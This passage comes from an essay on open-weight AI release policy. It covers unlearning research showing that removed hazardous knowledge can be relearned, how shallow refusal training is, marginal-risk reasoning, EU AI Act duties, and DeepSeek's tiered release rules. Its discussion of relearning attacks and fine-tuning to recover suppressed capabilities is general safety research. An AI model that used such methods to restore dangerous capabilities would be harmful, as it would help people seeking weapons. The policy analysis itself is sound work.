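*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, reports that existing unlearning methods mainly obscure knowledge and are no more robust than training a model to refuse. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) tested several well-known methods on hazardous biology and found that none could prevent a model from relearning it. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) proposes a technique that reduces, but does not eliminate, the knowledge an attacker recovers.

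Ordinary tests may lead a developer to choose the wrong unlearning method. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) found that, on three of the models tested, the methods that looked best before an attack allowed the most apparent recovery of removed knowledge afterwards. Not all of this recovery comes from hidden knowledge, though. In one case, unlearning had damaged a model so badly that its accuracy on general questions was 26 percent. Retraining raised this to 55 percent, so much of the apparent recovery was repair of the general damage.

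*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) combined filtering with suppression during the original training, using medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. To make the resulting one-billion-weight model match an unfiltered one, an attacker needed over 20 times as much medical text as after filtering alone. Stronger suppression somewhat weakened the rest of what the model had learned, though this trade-off improved as the models got larger. The result is promising, but the model was over a hundred times smaller than gpt-oss-120b.

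*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) prefers such early measures because nobody can reactivate a capability that a model never learned. It also warns that researchers have not yet established which training texts produce which capabilities. A developer may therefore filter out the obvious documents and still publish a model that has the dangerous capability.

### From erasure to release

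The argument that connects Mia's case with these experiments has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A developer cannot recall copies of published weights.
2. A later correction reaches only the copies whose holders install it.
3. Developers cannot reliably remove knowledge from a model after training it.
4. Therefore, a developer has to decide before release whether the model is safe enough to publish, and take the necessary precautions by then.

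The failed withdrawals of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the first LLaMA model support the first premise, and the second is true of any downloaded file. Together, the premises imply that developers have to make the decision before they publish the weights, however good unlearning becomes.

Because unlearning is unreliable (the third premise), a developer cannot rely on training a model on everything, removing the dangerous knowledge and publishing what is left. A developer that discovers dangerous knowledge during its final tests may have to train a new model or keep the existing one on its own servers. Any filtering of the training data therefore has to happen before training starts.

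The argument is sound, but its conclusion is only about timing. A developer that expects little harm from its model can accept all four statements and still publish the weights. To conclude that it should withhold them, one also has to show that the likely harm outweighs the benefits, and the erasure cases contain no evidence about that.

### How dangerous knowledge differs from Mia's data

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 10,000 people hold a model and 9,900 of them install a corrected version. The accusation against Mia is then gone from 99 percent of the copies, which is a large improvement for her. Now suppose that 20 of the 10,000 want to start an epidemic, and each has a 1 percent chance of succeeding with the old model's help. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is:

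1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%

The correction does not change this figure if all 20 are among the 100 people who keep the old file, and they have a strong reason to keep it. For the same reason, an output filter that protects Mia in most chatbots does not stop someone who wants the dangerous output. The case for acting before release is therefore stronger for dangerous capabilities than for most personal data. But some privacy cases are similar. If the weights contained the address of a woman hiding from a violent former partner, one person with the old file would be enough to put her in danger.

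Prevention is in one way easier for a body of knowledge than for false claims about a person, because the developer can identify the target before training. It knows that it doesn't want to help people make biological weapons, and it can ask experts for lists of terms and test questions. But nobody can list every false accusation against a private person, and Mia will probably complain only after the release.

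Dangerous knowledge is also harder to remove than personal information because a capable model might reconstruct missing biology from the rest of science, while a model that never saw the page about Mia has no way to work out what it said. Thinking Machines considers this an open question, and adds that dangerous technical knowledge may be too hard to distinguish from ordinary technical knowledge to remove cleanly. Nobody needs the accusation against Mia, but removing too much biology could make the model less useful to people developing vaccines.

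Erasure complaints and weapons risks also require different evidence. One memorised passage may be enough to support Mia's complaint, but a developer has to judge from several indirect tests whether a model would give a novice meaningful help with a weapon, because no single answer shows this. That is why METR's complaint about undisclosed thresholds is important.

Finally, Article 17 gives Mia a legal right to erasure. If one of its grounds applies, she doesn't have to show that erasure would benefit society as a whole, and the article contains no exception for accusations that other websites already repeat. By contrast, one of the main arguments for publishing a model with dangerous capabilities is that those capabilities are already available elsewhere.

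### The risk that a release adds

Marginal risk is the difference in risk between publishing a model and withholding it. When equally capable weights are already on Hugging Face, an attacker can use those, and keeping another such model private protects hardly anyone. OpenAI gave marginal risk more weight for gpt-oss than for its earlier releases. The argument is strong while several companies are publishing models of similar ability. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* describes Chinese open-weight models as unavoidable in the global AI landscape, so a developer elsewhere can seldom assume that withholding a model will keep its capabilities out of reach for long.

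Judging each release by its marginal risk can justify a series of steps that nobody would have accepted all at once. Suppose that a score of 60 on some test indicates serious danger, the best open model scores 40, and each new release beats the last by three points. Every developer can truthfully report that its model adds little, yet the seventh release passes 60. Wallace and colleagues warn of this problem and recommend considering absolute risk as well. The baseline can move quickly, as it did when Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 came out during OpenAI's assessment.

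Test scores can also miss part of the difference between models. A model that scores no higher than its rivals may be cheaper to run or easier to fine-tune, and so give more people the same capability. Withholding a model can be worthwhile even if a rival will soon match it, because a delay of several months gives people time to fix vulnerable software. It is less clear what they could do in that time about a biological threat.

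### What people gain from open weights

Even critics of particular releases accept that openness has benefits. Anthropic keeps its models' weights private, but its chief executive, Amodei (2026), in *Our position on open-weights models*, calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good because they cost nothing beyond the computing power to run them. Thinking Machines, which publishes models and sells a fine-tuning service, argues that expertise would otherwise become concentrated in a few companies. Open weights also let others inspect and revise the assumptions a developer has built into its model. These benefits do not depend on the commercial interest that both companies have in the debate.

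Much of the evidence on privacy, including Cooper and colleagues' book experiments, exists because researchers had the weights. Safety research has also benefited. Thinking Machines credits studies of open models with showing how shallow the training behind many refusals is.

A developer could give selected researchers access to the weights without publishing them. This would preserve part of the benefit of publication, but researchers would need the developer's permission, which they don't need once the weights are public. The developer chooses who gets access and what they may examine, and may want to read the results first, as METR's review of gpt-oss shows.

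Safety researchers do not always need the most capable model. Deeb and Roger mainly used one with 8 billion weights, and O'Brien and colleagues' models were deliberately uncompetitive. Such research is therefore a good reason to publish some models, but a weaker reason to publish one that could help people make weapons. Privacy tests are different because models vary in what they memorise, so Mia cannot find out what one company's model has memorised by testing another's.

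### The AI Act and open models

The EU's AI Act, a separate law from the GDPR, imposes duties on providers of general-purpose AI models. CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* puts the usual threshold for such a model at 10²³ computing operations during training, if it can generate text, sound, images or video. A model may count as presenting "systemic risk" if its training exceeds 10²⁵ operations or it meets other criteria.

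Open models below that level get a partial exemption. According to BDO's *Navigating the AI Act*, their providers do not have to keep technical documentation or supply information to businesses that build on the model, and providers outside the EU do not have to appoint a representative there. They must still comply with copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. LexBlog explains that the licence must let people obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model freely. The provider may still verify users as a reasonable safety measure.

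The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. The European Commission's *General FAQ* states that their providers, including providers of open-source models, must notify the Commission and take steps to ensure the model's safety and security. These duties do not ban publishing the weights, but the provider of an open model has to take most of those steps before release.

Computing power is a crude measure of danger. Two models trained with the same amount could contain very different amounts of information about pathogens if one developer had filtered its training data. But a developer can estimate computing power before training, when filtering is still possible. Under the timetable published in July 2025 and reported by EUbusiness, the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, and providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

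Other governments share these concerns but use different policy tools. An update to China's AI Safety Governance Framework, quoted by tech360.tv, warns that open-sourcing models will "widen their impact and complicate repairs". In July 2026, US officials were reportedly considering whether to ban companies from using Chinese open models. Amodei opposed such bans, partly because they would not stop an authoritarian government from building a powerful model and keeping it private. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints.

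### Release in stages

A developer can widen access gradually. Thinking Machines describes a sequence that starts with a small group using a hosted model, continues with monitored public access and may end with publication of the weights. Hosted fine-tuning can come before publication, since it lets customers adapt the model while the company keeps the weights and can revoke access. This gradual approach is meant to show the company how people misuse a model, and to give defenders time to prepare, while the company can still withdraw access. Anthropic took the first step with Claude Mythos Preview by giving a small group of trusted organisations early access.

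Thinking Machines relied mainly on testing before releasing its model Inkling. It ran internal tests, had four outside organisations examine the model, and fine-tuned it to estimate the worst case. It concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models. The full weights were on Hugging Face when the company announced the model in July 2026, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). The weights of the smaller Inkling-Small were to follow after testing, and the company had released them by the end of the month. The company acknowledges that it has not yet settled what evidence should justify moving from one stage to the next.

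DeepSeek has gone further towards a fixed rule. In December 2026 it published a risk policy that covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) explains that DeepSeek will place each model in one of three tiers, separately for each kind of risk:

- **L1:** The model is less capable than the strongest existing open-weight model. DeepSeek may publish it after safety tests.
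- **L2:** The model matches or exceeds the strongest open model but not the leading hosted ones. DeepSeek must carry out further analysis, reduce the risks and obtain internal approval.
- **L3:** The model matches or exceeds the leading models. DeepSeek may publish the weights only if it documents a sufficient margin of safety below its "red lines".

DeepSeek will test models intended for open release as people who download them would run them, without the safeguards of its hosted service. This is better than testing refusals in a finished chatbot. TechNode's account does not mention fine-tuning a model for harmful use, which was the central part of OpenAI's assessment.

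According to 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, a committee of at least seven people must approve DeepSeek's open releases at L2 and above. Its members come from the company's management, safety, legal, product and other teams, with outside experts when necessary. 刘 doubts whether companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with their commercial interests. DeepSeek also documents the safety margin internally, so outsiders may face the same problem that METR had with OpenAI's thresholds.

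If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, switch to another version or remove the dangerous capability, as 凤凰网's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026) reports. The unlearning experiments give little reason to trust that removing the capability will work unless DeepSeek trains a new model.

The policy combines marginal and absolute risk. L1 depends on what is already available, while the red lines are meant to stop a series of small steps from adding up to a dangerous result. But the red lines matter most for the upper tiers, and a model's tier depends on how it compares with other companies' models. A model that DeepSeek holds back at L2 could drop to L1 a few months later, with its weights unchanged, because someone else had published a stronger one.
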